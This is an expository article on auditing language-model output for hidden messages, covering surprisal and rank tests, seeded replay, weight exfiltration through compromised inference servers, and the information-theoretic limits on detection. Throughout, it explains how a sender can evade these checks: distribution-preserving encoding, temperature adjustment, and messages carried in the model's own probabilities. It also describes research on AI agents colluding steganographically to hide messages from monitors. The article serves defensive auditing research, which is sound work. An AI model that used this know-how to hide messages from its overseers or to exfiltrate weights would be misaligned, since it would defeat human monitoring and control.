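# Checking a language model's token choices against its own sampling distribution

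## What is being checked, and against what?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary so that only the intended reader suspects it is there. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with encryption, which scrambles a message's content but doesn't hide that the message exists, so a censor can block it. Large language models have made text a good carrier because they leave the choice of each token (a word or a piece of a word) open. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and separate software, the sampler, draws one at random. Someone who replaces the random draw with a deliberate choice can encode a message in the choices, and the text stays fluent as long as the chosen tokens were reasonably probable.

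In a white-box check for that replacement, an auditor runs a copy of the model over the text and compares each token with what honest sampling would give. One such check, a probability-only score, measures how improbable the tokens are under the model's own probabilities. The other, seeded replay, also requires the seed, a number from which the sampler derives all its random draws. The auditor uses the seed to recompute each draw and see whether it gives the token that the sender sent.

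### The sender, the receiver and the auditor

The usual roles come from Simmons's 1984 prisoners' problem, in which two prisoners plan an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they write and ends the correspondence if anything looks suspicious. Here, the sender is whoever determines the tokens, the receiver is whoever reads the hidden message out of them, and the warden is the auditor.

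The auditor has much more information than Simmons's warden, who sees only the letters. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) says a full specification contains the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision of the computation, the sampling settings and the seed, though a score based only on probabilities does not need the seed. The auditor also needs the system prompt, the user's prompt and every token already sent, because the probabilities at each position depend on everything before it. The auditor can then compute the probabilities at every position in one pass of the model over the prompt and the finished answer, without generating any text.

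People often check language models without access to their sampling distributions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), for instance, considers a customer who wants to know whether a provider is serving the advertised model. The customer has no access to weights or internal scores and is limited to at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. Comparing distributions of answers can help the customer identify the model, but it doesn't show why a particular token appears in a particular text.

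### From logits to a token

The raw output of the model at each position is a list of numbers, one per token in its vocabulary, called logits. A higher logit means a more probable token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For a token $i$ with logit $z_i$, and a temperature $T$,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens. A vocabulary of four, A, B, C and D, is enough to show how everything works. Suppose that their logits are 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

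Temperature is the number that divides the logits before they become probabilities, and a higher value flattens the distribution. At temperature 2, the same four tokens have probabilities of about 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. At temperature 0.5, they have about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit, so sampling almost always picks that token.

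Many systems then cut off the unlikely tail. A top-k filter keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. A top-p filter keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In the example at temperature 1, top-k with $k = 3$ removes D, and so does top-p with $p = 0.9$, because A and B together reach only 0.80 while A, B and C reach 0.95. The sampler rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 again (0.53, 0.32 and 0.16, after rounding), and D now has probability zero. The probabilities after temperature and filtering are the sampling distribution, which the auditor has to reproduce.

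The order of these steps can change which tokens are possible. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes applying temperature before the filters, whereas the sampling algorithm that Karvonen and colleagues print filters first. The two orders give identical results at temperature 1, the setting in both papers' main experiments, but not at temperature 2 with a top-p of 0.9. Filtering first then removes D as before, but applying temperature first reduces the total probability of A, B and C to 0.88, below the 0.9 cutoff, so D stays in. An auditor who used the right settings but filtered first would treat D as impossible, when an honest server that applied temperature first could well have sent it.

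The sampler then draws a token, usually with a pseudorandom generator rather than true randomness. The generator takes the seed and the position in the text and returns a number that looks random but is fully determined by those two inputs. One common rule, inverse-transform sampling, lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that A occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.50, B from 0.50 to 0.80, C from 0.80 to 0.95 and D the rest. If the generator returns 0.62, the token is B. The other common rule, Gumbel-max sampling, adds seeded noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest result. Under either rule, each token appears with its proper probability over many seeds, but any single seed always gives the same token, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The sampler appends that token to the context, and the model starts on the next position.

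### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, $-\log_2 p_i$, measured in bits. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another. Entropy is the surprisal to expect from honest sampling at one position: multiply each token's surprisal by its probability and add up the results. All the examples that follow use this distribution, at temperature 1 and without a filter:

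| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.22 |
| Entropy | | | 1.65 |

The average surprisal over a whole text is its cross-entropy score. A text of four tokens A, B, A, C, with this same distribution at each position, scores about 1.62 bits. This is close to the entropy of 1.65 bits, which is the score expected on average for text sampled from that distribution. Some writers prefer perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. An entropy of 1.65 bits corresponds to a perplexity of about 3.1, roughly as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. In real text, entropy varies by position, from close to zero where only one continuation makes sense to high where many are plausible.

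Entropy also limits how much a sender can hide. A sender who wants the text to have exactly the statistics of honest output can convey at most the entropy, here 1.65 bits per token, whereas one who did not care about discovery could pick freely among four tokens and convey 2 bits with each. Rinberg and colleagues take this limit, a standard result, from the steganography literature.

The probability-only score compares a text with everything the model might have written, while seeded replay compares it with the one text the model should have written. In the example, if the sender sends C, an auditor without the seed sees a token with a surprisal of 2.74 bits. Honest sampling produces that token 15 percent of the time, so the auditor can conclude almost nothing from it. An auditor who has the seed can recompute the draw of 0.62 and knows that the token should have been B.

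### Where a message can enter

A message can get into the text at three places, but the checks cover only one.

The check covers the selection of the token, after the model has computed the probabilities. In this case, the logits and the seed are genuine, but whoever controls the sampler sends a token other than the one drawn. Most published techniques for hiding messages in machine-written text work at this step. Yan and colleagues, who count 148 steganographic methods of all kinds, observe that most of those based on language models access the model only through its next-token probabilities. Several recent methods guarantee that the distribution at each step stays exactly the same, which makes them hard to detect with a score based only on probabilities. A replay can still expose the sender, because a token chosen with the right probability is often not the one the recorded seed produces.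 In the four-token example, two independent draws differ more than 60% of the time.

An adversary can also insert a message by choosing a seed under which correct sampling produces the desired tokens. A replay with that seed then matches at every position. Rinberg and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the seed comes from a trusted generator the adversary cannot influence.

Finally, training or instructions may lead the model itself to give higher probabilities to the tokens that carry the message. The auditor's copy, running on the same context, gives those tokens the same probabilities, so honest sampling from that distribution passes both checks. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case in a footnote, noting that their scheme does not defend against a model that reveals its own weights as "intended behavior".

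Both checks test how tokens were selected, and neither specifically detects hidden messages. Karvonen and colleagues use seeded replay mainly to find servers that run a cheaper, lower-precision copy of a model, use the wrong temperature, or have a buggy sampler. None of these faults carries hidden content. A failed check is evidence that the server departed from its specification, but finding out why takes further investigation.

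### Tampered servers and encoding agents

The value of the checks depends heavily on what is suspected of being at fault. In the scenario of Rinberg and colleagues, the model is sound but the inference server, the computer that runs it for users, is compromised. An attacker controls the server and wants to smuggle the model's weights out of the data centre inside its answers. Text is an attractive route because providers cannot block it and still do business, which requires them to let large volumes of data, often hundreds of gigabytes a day, flow in and out. The attacker can alter every outgoing message but has no other way to get the weights out, since the scenario excludes stolen disks and side channels such as the timing of responses. Karvonen and colleagues consider a provider that made a mistake or took a shortcut. In both cases the fault lies in how the model is served, and a trusted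 copy of the model shows what the output should have been.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), by Motwani and colleagues, studies agents that use steganography to hide messages in their outputs from a monitor. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which draws on that line of work, models can do this through subtle shifts in word choice and phrasing, and they succeed more often when sender and receiver share background knowledge that the overseer lacks. Such an agent normally has no control over its sampler, so it can encode a message only through its probabilities. Neither check can detect that message, because it is part of the model's own computation. If the agent or its operator runs the model with custom sampling code, the message can instead be encoded in token selection, and an auditor who can obtain the weights, context and seed can check for it in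 the same way as on a tampered server.

Researchers who study colluding agents have therefore tried other tests. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026), for example, edits or paraphrases an agent's last message instead of examining its token choices. Most published work on token-level checks concerns the tampered server, so its detection rates are weak evidence of how well those checks would catch an agent whose probabilities already contain the message.

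### Where the method came from

Steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, is older than language models. In 1998 Cachin defined the security of steganography in information-theoretic terms, by how far the distribution of texts with hidden messages differs from that of innocent texts. Nechta and Fionov (2011), in *Applying statistical methods to text steganography*, surveyed ways of hiding information in translations, generated text and syntax, and found that statistical analysis played an important part in exposing them. Later detectors were mostly neural networks that learn the difference from examples. Yan and colleagues count 60 countermeasures and note that few of them use large language models yet. A detector of this kind has only the text to work from and has to estimate what innocent text looks like.

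A more direct precursor is Adam Karvonen's *Using an LLM Perplexity Filter to Detect Weight Exfiltration* (2024), which proposes running a small language model over all data that leaves the inference servers and blocking or flagging anything with high perplexity. Karvonen argued that the filter could be quite leaky because the weights are so large. At 1 gigabyte of unfiltered traffic a day, a thief would need 2,000 days to remove 2 terabytes. A commenter objected that natural language has enough entropy to hide arbitrary bits, and that low perplexity only shows that a text is compressible, so the defender might as well compress it and cap the upload. Karvonen replied that the filter would still reduce the amount of hidden data per token, but he had no measurements of how much. Rinberg and colleagues, including Karvonen, later supported the objection when they wrote that a capable adversary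 can easily keep the perplexity of a whole sequence low while encoding hidden data.

The perplexity filter used a small stand-in model, so its probabilities only approximated the sender's. In two papers from November 2025, by Rinberg and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues, the auditor instead runs the sender's own model with the sender's own settings, and also uses the seed. Karvonen and colleagues kept the older idea as a baseline, measuring the plain cross-entropy of the tokens under the correct model, because this doesn't require providers to cooperate over seeds, which many may not do.

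## What can a score based on the probabilities alone catch?

An auditor who has the model but not the seed cannot know which token the sampler should have drawn at a given position. But over a longer text, probable and improbable tokens should appear about as often as the model's probabilities imply. A sender who picks tokens to convey a message usually changes those frequencies, and a score based on the probabilities alone measures that change. How soon the auditor can detect the sender depends mostly on how many tokens carry the message, but also on which feature of the frequencies the auditor measures.

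### Comparing surprisal with its expected value

The simplest probability-only score is the average surprisal of the text. Its main drawback is that it varies widely among correctly sampled texts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a correctly sampled list of consecutive numbers has a lower average surprisal than a correctly sampled list of random numbers, because consecutive numbers are easier for the model to predict. An auditor who set one threshold for all texts could flag the correctly sampled random numbers and miss a message hidden in more predictable text.

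The auditor can correct for this, because the probabilities that give the surprisal of the token sent also give the surprisal to expect. For a text of $n$ tokens, the standardised score is

$$Z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n} V_t}}, \qquad V_t = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,(-\log_2 p_{t,i} - H_t)^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token sent at position $t$, $H_t$ is the entropy at that position, and $V_t$ is the variance of the surprisal under honest sampling. If the sampling is honest, each difference $s_t - H_t$ is zero on average, whatever tokens came before, so the differences tend to cancel out. For a long enough honest text, $Z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so about 1 in 740 such texts scores above 3, and about 1 in 370 scores either above 3 or below $-3$. A high score means the text is more surprising than it should be, and a very negative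 score means it is too predictable.

In the four-token example, honest surprisal has a mean of 1.65 bits and a standard deviation of 0.86. Suppose a sender uses all four tokens equally often, which conveys 2 bits per token. The mean rises to 2.45 bits, largely because D, which has a surprisal of 4.32 bits, now appears a quarter of the time instead of one time in 20. After $n$ tokens, the total surprisal is expected to exceed the honest mean by about $0.80n$ bits, while the standard deviation of the honest total is about $0.86\sqrt{n}$ bits. The expected score is therefore about $0.93\sqrt{n}$, which reaches 3 after about 11 tokens.

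A sender might instead choose only one token in 20 this way and let the sampler draw the rest. The average excess then falls to 0.04 bits, and the expected score reaches 3 only after about 4,200 tokens. This length grows with the inverse square of the share of chosen tokens, so halving the share quadruples it. A sender who chooses one token in 20 conveys about 420 bits before the expected score reaches 3, compared with about 22 bits for one who chooses every token.

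A sender can also make the text too predictable. A sender who uses only A and B, equally often, conveys 1 bit per token and lowers the average to 1.37 bits. An alarm for high perplexity misses this, because the perplexity falls from 3.1 to 2.6. A two-sided test needs about 86 tokens to catch it, compared with 11 in the first case, because the average has moved by only 0.28 bits.

At these lengths the expected score only just reaches the threshold, so the auditor would catch the sender about half the time. With a threshold of 3, an auditor who scores a million honest answers a day and flags deviations in either direction would also get about 2,700 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 4.9 cuts this to about one a day. The table shows what greater certainty requires, using the normal approximation throughout.

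| How the sender picks tokens | Tokens until the expected score reaches 3 | Tokens for a 95% chance of passing 3 | Tokens until the expected score reaches 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally often | 11 | 34 | 28 |
| All four equally often, at one position in 20 | 4,200 | 10,400 | 11,100 |
| Only A and B, equally often | 86 | 130 | 230 |

Few answers reach 10,000 tokens, so to catch a patient sender the auditor has to pool many answers from the same server. Pooling works if the server tampers with all of them, but if it tampers with only one in 100, the other 99 dilute the evidence.

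### Ranks and cumulative positions

The average surprisal can stay the same even when the token frequencies change. Suppose the sender chooses A and B 43.5% of the time each, and C and D 6.5% each. The average is still 1.65 bits, so $Z$ stays near zero however long the text is. The standard deviation falls only from 0.86 to 0.85 bits.

Some auditors instead use a token's rank, its place in the order from most to least probable. In real vocabularies, where ranks run into the thousands, they often take the logarithm so that a few very unlikely tokens don't dominate. The average rank doesn't help here, because it is 1.76 for this sender and 1.75 for an honest one. But B, the second-ranked token, appears 43.5% of the time instead of 30%, so after about 100 tokens its expected count is three standard deviations too high. The auditor therefore has to check how the ranks are spread as well as their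 average.

In real text the probabilities change at every position, so the auditor can't count how often one rank appears and compare it with a fixed figure. The auditor can use cumulative positions instead. At each step, the auditor divides a line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, ordered from most to least probable, with each stretch as long as its token's probability. The auditor then marks a random point inside the stretch for the token sent. Honest sampling picks each token with probability equal to the length of its stretch, so the point is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, however certain the model was. The auditor can therefore collect the points from the whole text and test whether they are uniform. The Cramér–von Mises test, for instance, sorts the points and adds up the squared gaps between them and evenly spaced ones.

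A test of this kind can need less text than a test of the average surprisal. The sender who uses only A and B leaves the line empty above 0.80, where honest sampling would put a fifth of the points. The chance that 30 honest tokens all fall below 0.80 is about 1 in 800, so 30 tokens are enough to make the gap suspicious, compared with 86 for the average. The figure of 30 assumes the auditor was already looking for missing improbable tokens. An auditor who tries many such tests has to make each one stricter to limit false alarms, which loses some of the saving in text.

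None of these tests can detect a message that leaves the distribution unchanged. According to Yan and colleagues, methods designed for provable security mostly aim to leave it unchanged.

### Perplexity filters and tests of whole answers

Researchers have mostly used such statistics to detect wrong models or wrong settings. Karvonen's 2024 perplexity filter is an exception, meant to stop stolen weights from being smuggled out in the text. It is a one-sided alarm that flags only high perplexity, so the sender with A and B escapes it. Rinberg and colleagues rank it just above syntactic filtering, which uses simple patterns to flag text such as long runs of digits, and they regard both as first defences that need few resources.

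A customer who cannot see any probabilities can still compare whole answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers from a provider and another from a trusted copy of the model, and test whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. Their most effective version counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Writing $k$ for that count, $y_P$ for an answer from the trusted copy and $y_Q$ for one from the provider, they estimate

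$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

where a prime marks a second, independent answer to the same prompt. This quantity, the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero if both sources have the same distribution. It grows when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models, using 25 prompts at a time and answers of up to 50 tokens. The altered versions included quantised models, whose weights the provider stores at lower precision to save money. With an average of 10 answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to commercial services offering four Llama models, and 11 of 31 differed from the weights Meta had released.

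One of their test cases, models altered to add a watermark, comes close to a hidden message. A watermark is a statistical mark in the token choices that lets its owner recognise the text later, and Rinberg and colleagues treat it as a very small hidden message, often just one bit indicating whether the mark is there. The test detected this watermark well because it adds a fixed amount to the logits of some tokens, which shifts the distribution noticeably. The result doesn't carry over to a message that shifts the distribution less.

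*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on three unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a service delivers the model faithfully, because the test covers only the answers in the sample.

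Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make more use of the trusted copy's probabilities. For each prompt they request one answer from the provider and generate 100 with the trusted copy. They score every answer by its log-rank, the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks under the trusted model, after finding that this separated models better than four other scores, including plain likelihood. They then work out where the provider's answer falls among the reference answers. If $a_i$ is the score of the provider's answer to prompt $i$, and $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{im}$ are the scores of the $m$ reference answers,

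$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{a_{ij} < a_i\} + U_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{a_{ij} = a_i\}\right)$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the provider serves the same model with the same settings, $r_i$ should be uniform. Zhu and colleagues check this over 100 prompts with the Cramér–von Mises test. The idea is the same as with cumulative positions, applied to whole answers instead of tokens. It needs so many reference answers because the distribution of a whole answer's score has no simple formula, whereas the auditor can read a token's position directly from the model's probabilities.

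To allow for providers that cheat only some of the time, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. The averages were between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models. For 8-bit versions, they were 0.13 for a Llama model and 0.05 for a Gemma and a Mistral model. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so at an average of 0.05 it flagged a cheating provider no more often than it would flag an honest one. The test did much better when the provider secretly added a jailbreaking prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safety training. The averages were then 0.86 to 0.90. Zhu and colleagues did not test it against an adversary who knows how it works.

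These methods are poorly suited to finding a message in a particular text. The rank-based test reduces each answer to a single average, which hardly changes when a message alters a few tokens. Rinberg and colleagues note that tests of this kind check whether distributions are similar and don't show that any given answer was sampled correctly.

### Scoring each token under the correct model

Karvonen and colleagues tested their cross-entropy baseline under nearly the conditions considered here, with the correct model, the full context and every token available. Each model answered 2,000 chat prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer, at temperature 1, with a top-k of 50 and a top-p of 0.95. They introduced one fault at a time and computed the cross-entropy of the resulting text under the correct configuration. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, converted to bits. The averages exclude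 tokens that have probability zero under the auditor's copy, nearly always because a filter has removed them. The last column shows how common these tokens were.

| Configuration | Average surprisal (bits) | Tokens with probability zero |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, various hardware | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.04% to 0.05% |
| Wrong seed | 0.74 | 0.04% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.85% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.81 | 0.92% |
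| 1% of tokens picked at random from the top 2 | 0.72 | 0.28% |
| 1% of tokens picked at random from the top 32 | 0.74 | 0.91% |
| 4-bit weights, temperature lowered to 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.39% |

The higher temperature stands out clearly because it makes improbable tokens more common, and surprisal measures how improbable each token is. The wrong seed does not show up at all, because text sampled with another seed still comes from the same distribution.

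The random picks are the closest thing in these experiments to a hidden message. Karvonen and colleagues meant them to simulate a software bug that makes the sampler ignore the probabilities for one token in 100. If the bits of a well-encrypted message determined those picks, the text would have the same statistics. When the picks come from the top 32 tokens, the average surprisal over the permitted tokens barely changes, but tokens that should have been impossible become about 20 times as common. On average, the faulty sampler would produce about nine of these per thousand tokens, compared with fewer than one for a correct sampler. An auditor could therefore learn more from counting impossible tokens than from averaging the surprisal of the rest, at least until the sender learns to pick only tokens that the filters permit.

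Differences between honest configurations also limit what a checker can detect by collecting more text. Karvonen and colleagues found that cross-entropy differs slightly but consistently between types of graphics processor, enough for a classifier to detect the hardware. In the table, the honest averages differ by about 0.01 bits. A sender in the four-token example who chose one token in 100, using all four equally often, would raise the average by 0.008 bits. If honest machines differ by more than that, a checker cannot tell the sender from a change of hardware, however long the text.

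Cross-entropy needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as seeded replay to detect some faults, such as quantisation. This is probably because 4-bit weights shift the average in the table by less than 0.1 bits, while the surprisal of single tokens has a standard deviation of about 1.3 bits. By the same arithmetic as in the four-token example, the auditor would need 2,000 to 3,000 tokens to detect this shift. Seeded replay detected the same fault reliably after 100 to 500 tokens.

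Cross-entropy did better in a few cases. The replay margin measures how far each token departs from the replayed draw. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which varies more between honest machines than the other models, the plain average of this margin failed to detect a temperature of 1.1. Even with 10,000 tokens, it was no better than chance at false-alarm rates below 1%. Cross-entropy detected the change, and it also caught the bug with picks from the top 2 tokens, which the average replay margin missed. Giving more weight to the largest replay margins restored replay's performance on the bug. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several scores side by side, since all of them take little computation once the auditor has the logits.

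The baseline failed most seriously when the provider could adapt. A provider that uses quantised weights produces text with too much surprisal, but it can lower the temperature until the average surprisal matches an honest provider's. Against this attack on Llama 3.1 8B, detectors based on cross-entropy fell to near chance, while seeded replay remained accurate. Someone hiding a message could similarly offset more surprising token choices with less surprising ones.

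The experiment may somewhat overstate how complete this failure is. In the table, the adapted model averages 0.66 bits, which is below the honest range, so its text had become too predictable. Karvonen and colleagues treated a score on the honest side of the baseline as no evidence of a fault and set the detector's performance to chance in such cases. This was reasonable, because they did not want to penalise a provider whose machine happened to match the auditor's unusually well. But a two-sided test could have detected the gap of 0.06 bits with about 5,000 tokens, by the arithmetic above. A two-sided test on the average would help little for Qwen3-8B, where the adapted model averaged 0.37 against an honest 0.37 to 0.38 in the paper's natural-log units.

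### Detection rates on text with hidden messages

Few recent experiments measure how well probabilities reveal actual hidden messages. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) comes closest, although its detector scores the text with two small models that did not write it. Dimgba and Williams generated answers of about 64 or 256 tokens with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and hid messages in them by two linguistic methods. Rank encoding puts one bit in every token by restricting which of the model's more probable tokens the sender may use. Synonym encoding replaces words in a finished answer with synonyms and holds only one to four bits per answer.

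The detector combines 17 features, 15 of which come from token probabilities, such as perplexity, the variance of the log probabilities and the share of very improbable tokens. Dimgba and Williams tested it on topics absent from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.99 for rank encoding and 0.73 for synonym encoding. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen text with a message scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

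These figures overstate how well the detector would work in use. When Dimgba and Williams set the threshold to flag about 1% of clean answers, the detector caught 51 of 104 rank-encoded messages and 1 of 104 synonym-encoded ones. A looser threshold caught all the rank-encoded messages and led to the disruption of 72 of the synonym-encoded ones, but it also flagged 35 of 104 clean answers, and no operator could rewrite or investigate a third of all honest traffic for long.

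The sample sizes above would predict this gap between the two methods. Rank encoding affects every token, so even a short answer contains plenty of evidence. Synonym encoding may change 4 tokens in 256, or one in 64. If the sender in the four-token example chose tokens at that rate, using all four equally often, the expected score would take about 43,000 tokens to reach 3. Substituted words may well be more surprising than the tokens in that example, since the sender picks them from a fixed list without consulting the model, but a 256-token answer still provides little evidence.

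An auditor with the sender's own model and settings should do better than Dimgba and Williams's detector, because the scores would no longer include differences between two models, though how much better is an open question. Their rates are also weak evidence about more careful encoders, because they chose methods that leave statistical traces and included none that preserve the distribution.

Even methods of that kind may leave traces when they run on real computers. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) cites work by Cao, Wang and Hu on detecting finite-precision artifacts in supposedly provably secure schemes through "low-probability vanishing". A computer stores probabilities with a limited number of digits, and rounding can make an encoder skip very improbable tokens that honest sampling would occasionally produce. The auditor would then look for a gap at the end of the cumulative line,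 as with the sender who never uses C or D, but a much smaller one. If the missing tokens had a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, the auditor would have to see about 6,600 tokens without any of them before their absence was as unlikely as an honest score above 3.

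## How do entropy and temperature let a message escape such a score?

A sender can escape every score based on probabilities by making texts with hidden messages follow the same distribution as honest texts. The entropy of the text limits how much the sender can convey this way. Entropy rises with temperature and varies with the kind of text, so this limit does too.

### When no test can beat guessing

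Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that a text is innocent or that it carries a message. Let $P$ be the distribution of honest texts and $Q$ the distribution of texts with hidden messages. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between them, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

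The sum runs over all possible texts $x$. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a method perfectly secure when the divergence is zero.

If $P$ and $Q$ are identical, no test can detect hidden messages. Every test amounts to a list of texts to flag, and the texts on that list have the same total probability whether or not the sender is hiding anything. A test that flags 1% of texts without messages therefore also flags 1% of texts with them, which is no better than flagging one text in 100 at random. Better statistics, faster computers and longer texts don't help. Knowing the sender's method doesn't help either, as long as the key shared by the sender and the receiver stays secret.

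If the divergence is small but not zero, it limits how well a test can do. For a test with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and miss rate $\beta$,

$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Suppose the auditor wants to catch 95% of messages and accepts false alarms on 1% of honest texts. The left side is then 4.2 bits, so the text has to be long enough for its total divergence to reach that amount. If the tokens are independent and always have the same distribution, the divergence of $n$ tokens is $n$ times that of one, as *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) notes. In real text, the contributions vary by position but still add up. The table applies this to the four-token example at temperature 1.

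| How the sender picks tokens | Divergence per token (bits) | Tokens that any test needs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| All four equally often | 0.35 | 12 |
| A and B 43.5% of the time each, C and D 6.5% each | 0.10 | 42 |
| All four equally often, at one random position in 20 | 0.0016 | 2,600 |
| With the honest probabilities | 0 | No number is enough |

Because the divergence is positive, a test of the ranks can detect the sender who uses A and B 43.5% of the time each, even though the standardised score $Z$ cannot. None of these tests can detect a sender who matches the honest probabilities exactly in every context.

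### Security against feasible tests

Cachin's definition makes no assumption about the auditor's computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) instead considers only tests that an auditor could feasibly run. It proves that if one-way functions exist, messages can be hidden so that no polynomial-time auditor can detect them with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but nearly all modern encryption depends on them. Polynomial time means that the auditor's computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the secret key's length.

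The definition of detection in this theorem is generous to the warden. The warden can draw as many honest samples as it likes, and then receives texts from a source that is either the encoder or an honest sampler. The warden even chooses the messages that the encoder has to hide. Its advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{encoder}] - \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest sampler}]\big|$$

Hopper and colleagues show that a warden with a substantial advantage in detecting hidden messages could also break a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function. An auditor who found a general test for hidden messages would therefore have broken a basic tool of cryptography.

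The theorem also requires some randomness in the text. Hopper and colleagues divide the communication into blocks and assume that each has a min-entropy above 1 bit. Min-entropy is the surprisal of the most probable outcome, so every outcome must have a probability below one half. A single token in the example just fails this condition, because A has a probability of exactly 0.50. But a block can be longer than one token. The most probable pair, AA, has a probability of 0.25, which gives a min-entropy of 2 bits. At temperature 0.5, a pair still meets the condition, with a min-entropy of 1.09 bits. At temperature zero, every block has a min-entropy of zero, however long it is.

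Rinberg and colleagues restate the result for an auditor with a fixed false-alarm rate. If a test flags a share $\alpha$ of honest texts, some encoding method produces messages that the test catches with probability at most $\alpha + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance of breaking the pseudorandom function. If $\alpha$ is 1% and the function is secure, the auditor catches at most slightly more than 1% of these messages. In this version, the message can be almost as long as the min-entropy of the text, but the encoder may be too slow to use in practice.

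Both guarantees cover an auditor who has the text and the model's probabilities, but not one who also has the seed.

### Entropy as the upper limit

The sender cannot hide an unlimited amount, however good the method. Let $M$ be the message, $K$ the secret key and $X$ the text, and write $H$ for entropy in bits. If the receiver can always recover the message, then

$$H(M) = I(M;X \mid K) \le H(X \mid K) \le H(X)$$

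Here $I(M;X \mid K)$ is the information that the text gives about the message to someone who has the key. The key was fixed before the sender chose the message, so the key alone gives no information about the message. All $H(M)$ bits must therefore come from the text, which cannot supply more information than its entropy, $H(X)$. If the sender also matches the honest distribution, $H(X)$ is the entropy of honest text, so a perfectly hidden and recoverable message carries at most that many bits.

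Some methods come close to the limit. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that, for sources in which each letter depends on a limited number of earlier ones, the number of hidden bits per letter can approach the source's entropy as blocks get longer. According to Rinberg and colleagues, steganographic methods for language models can also hide almost as many bits as the entropy of the response. Watermarks convey far less, because their designers want them to survive editing and the detector usually shares only a small key. Even the best watermarks carry only about 1 bit per 128 bits of entropy. Their low capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much a sender can hide in unedited text.

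### Lowering the temperature

Temperature changes the limit directly. The table gives the entropy of the four-token distribution at several temperatures and the shortest text that could hide 128 bits, the length of a common type of encryption key.

| Temperature | Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Entropy (bits per token) | Tokens for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Impossible |
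| 0.5 | 0.68, 0.25, 0.06, 0.01 | 1.17 | 110 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.65 | 78 |
| 2 | 0.38, 0.29, 0.21, 0.12 | 1.89 | 68 |

As the temperature rises, the entropy approaches its maximum of 2 bits. At lower temperatures, a sender who wants to match the distribution has to send A most of the time. At temperature zero, honest sampling always produces A, except when rounding reverses a near-tie. The sender then has no choice left, because an auditor can detect any other token without a seed.

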